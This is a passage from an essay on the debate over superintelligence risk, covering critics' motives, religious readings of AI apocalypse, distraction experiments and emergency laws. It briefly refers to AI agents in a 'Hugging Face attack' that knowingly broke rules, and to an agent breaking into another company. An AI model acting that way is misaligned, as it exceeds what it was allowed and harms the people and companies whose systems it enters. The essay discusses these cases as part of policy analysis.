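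People on the other side have motives too. New Humanist notes that Peter Thiel, one of the first to warn that fear could lead to too much regulation, has invested in several AI companies. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people, including the paper's own author, would like it to be true.

The critics' theory that these warnings are marketing has most difficulty explaining the people who resign. Mrinank Sharma, a prominent safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril", as Gray (2026) recounts in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, when it was about to sell shares to the public, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Some warnings also lead to demands that would ruin the business. Common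 Dreams reported that the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on superintelligence after Wang declared that it was arriving.

Many people who warn about AI are sincere, but they can still be wrong. People who work on AI safety also spend years among colleagues who share their fears.

It is more useful to ask what someone wants done and who would lose by it. A researcher who wants to halt the work that made her career valuable has little to gain. An executive who wants strict licences may be equally sincere, but his company would face fewer competitors if only the largest companies could afford to meet the conditions. ITWeb's worry about "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control its regulators, applies much better to the executive.

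O'Sullivan's proposals don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. He wants workers to have a say in the software that manages them, and citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He also suggests that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Someone who fears an AI takeover could support all four proposals, and would probably insist on the last two.

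### A religion without God

Some scholars think the story is popular because it is familiar. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the books of Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation. Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, calls the modern version "Apocalyptic AI". Its authors almost all reject the God of the Bible, but he finds the same structure in their work:

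| | Ancient apocalypses | Apocalyptic AI |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the world | Evil powers make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will soon put it right | God | The evolution of technology |
| Where people will then live | A new kingdom without evil | Cyberspace |
| What they will be like | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds that live for ever as software |
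| What happens to the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them |

Geraci argues that people should be able to recognise the religious ideas in these predictions and debate them openly, because the predictions influence public discussion and research funding whether or not they come true. He doesn't claim that containing religious ideas makes the predictions wrong.

His comparison fits Kurzweil much better than people who fear a takeover. Carlsmith's six premises, for example, include no promise of eternal life. Nosthoff extends the comparison by describing superintelligence as a god who might save or punish. She reports that Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, had employees chant "Feel the AGI!" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental work). Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi use a different comparison in *AI as Social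 Technology* (2026), where they object to writers who treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will dissolve flawed human institutions and leave only progress.

In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the Singularity story to a group of overlapping movements. TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these movements hope to transform humanity or settle the universe, and Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited some of their ideals from twentieth-century eugenics.

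This history may explain why some people want to build AGI, but it doesn't show whether AGI would be dangerous. Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the history. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a defined purpose. Nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should do or the conditions in which it must work. Gebru and Torres prefer systems built for specific tasks. Yudkowsky could accept that argument, though he would disagree with them about almost everything else.

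If the fear of superintelligence came from Christianity, people in other cultures might be less afraid. The science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan thinks this is true of many Chinese people. He spoke to Annalee Newitz for a New Scientist article that 72news.ru summarised in October 2026. Chen says that Chinese tradition has no single all-powerful God and regards its deities as something like powerful neighbours with official duties, so Chinese people tend to imagine AI as a tool, a bureaucrat, a helper or a member of the family. He says the deepest fear in China is of being late for another industrial revolution, whereas Americans ask who will save or condemn them.

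Geraci describes something similar in Japan, where Shinto priests performed rituals when factories introduced their first industrial robots. Bing Song, of the Berggruen Institute China Center, argues that Daoist and Buddhist thinkers have long imagined living alongside beings more powerful than humans. But Big Think points out that early practitioners of these traditions often criticised machines, so it is risky to explain modern attitudes by picking ancient ideas that happen to fit.

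The fear isn't only Western. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, co-wrote a 2024 paper in Science about extreme risks from AI with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A misaligned system would be no safer in a country where people thought of it as a helpful neighbour. If Chen is right about China, fear of being late could even lead people there to build one sooner.

Resemblance to a religious story is weak evidence against a prediction. A forecast that rising seas will flood a city resembles the story of Noah, but we judge it by measuring the sea. The resemblance is still a reason to check for habits that have misled believers before, such as holding on to a prediction unchanged after its date has passed, or being unable to say what evidence would count against it. Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, and people who repeat his argument should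 be able to explain what they have learned from that.

### Does fear of superintelligence distract people?

Critics often complain that people who worry about a future superintelligence neglect those whom AI is harming now. Carnegie Endowment (2023) made an early version of this argument before Britain's first AI summit, which focused on safety and gave less attention to democracy, privacy, labour and human rights. O'Sullivan describes warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who watch violence and child abuse so that AI can learn to filter it out. He thinks the public overlooks these people when it debates extinction.

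The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance so they couldn't fit the analysis to the results. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of harm today, or a benefit, and then reported how much different risks worried them.

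Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe. The headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fearing one danger makes them fear another less.

But the experiments measured what people said soon after reading headlines. A parliament has limited time and a foundation has limited money, so either might neglect warehouse workers even if voters didn't. O'Sullivan's main examples are laws and government bodies. He notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned civil rights and labour but put its strongest obligations on developers of very large models. Britain's AI Security Institute also concentrates on extreme risks.

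These examples show that governments paid attention to powerful future systems, but they don't show that those governments would otherwise have protected workers. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and American warehouse workers didn't get stronger protection in its place. The European Union's AI Act covers high-risk uses of today's systems as well as dangers from the most capable models, so one law can address both. As Jotwell points out, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to laws about superintelligence doesn't apply to laws about deepfakes or lost jobs.

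Fear can also distract people from who is responsible. ITWeb objects to the claim that AI systems have "gone rogue" because the phrase turns a company's mistake into a story about a machine. Somebody gave the system its permissions and decided how closely to watch it. That warning is useful when reading about the Hugging Face attack, although human mistakes don't explain why the agents knowingly broke the rules.

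ITWeb calls for independent testing, compulsory incident reports, penalties for preventable failures and clear rules about who can stop a launch. These measures would help investigate both a biased hiring program and an agent that breaks into another company, so people who disagree about superintelligence could campaign for them together. Narayanan and Kapoor also look for policies that both sides can support but warn that even the easier ones will be difficult to put into practice.

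### Fear and emergency laws

New Humanist raises a different worry, that frightened democracies will give governments emergency powers and struggle to take them back. It says AI laws should be open to public debate and legal challenge, limited in scope and reversible. Britain and the US created their AI safety institutes without legislation from Parliament or Congress, though both institutes could so far only make recommendations. The EU's AI Act did go through an elected parliament and requires regular reviews, but it has no firm expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it.

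Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose drastic measures, arguing that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, rules designed to contain a superintelligence will make AI's real problems, such as inequality, much worse. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover. In the Flash Crash of 2010, for example, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast.

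Resilience works when people survive the first failure and can learn from it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence wouldn't give people that chance. Bengio told New Humanist that people had decades to respond to climate change but might not have as long to deal with catastrophic risks from AI. If he is right, a government that waited for clear proof could act too late.

Legislators could reduce the danger of permanent emergency powers by giving each law an expiry date, so that they would have to vote again to keep it. This would work well for a power to inspect data centres, since little would be lost if it lapsed for a month, but badly for a ban on building superintelligence, because a company could prepare during the ban and start building the day it expired.
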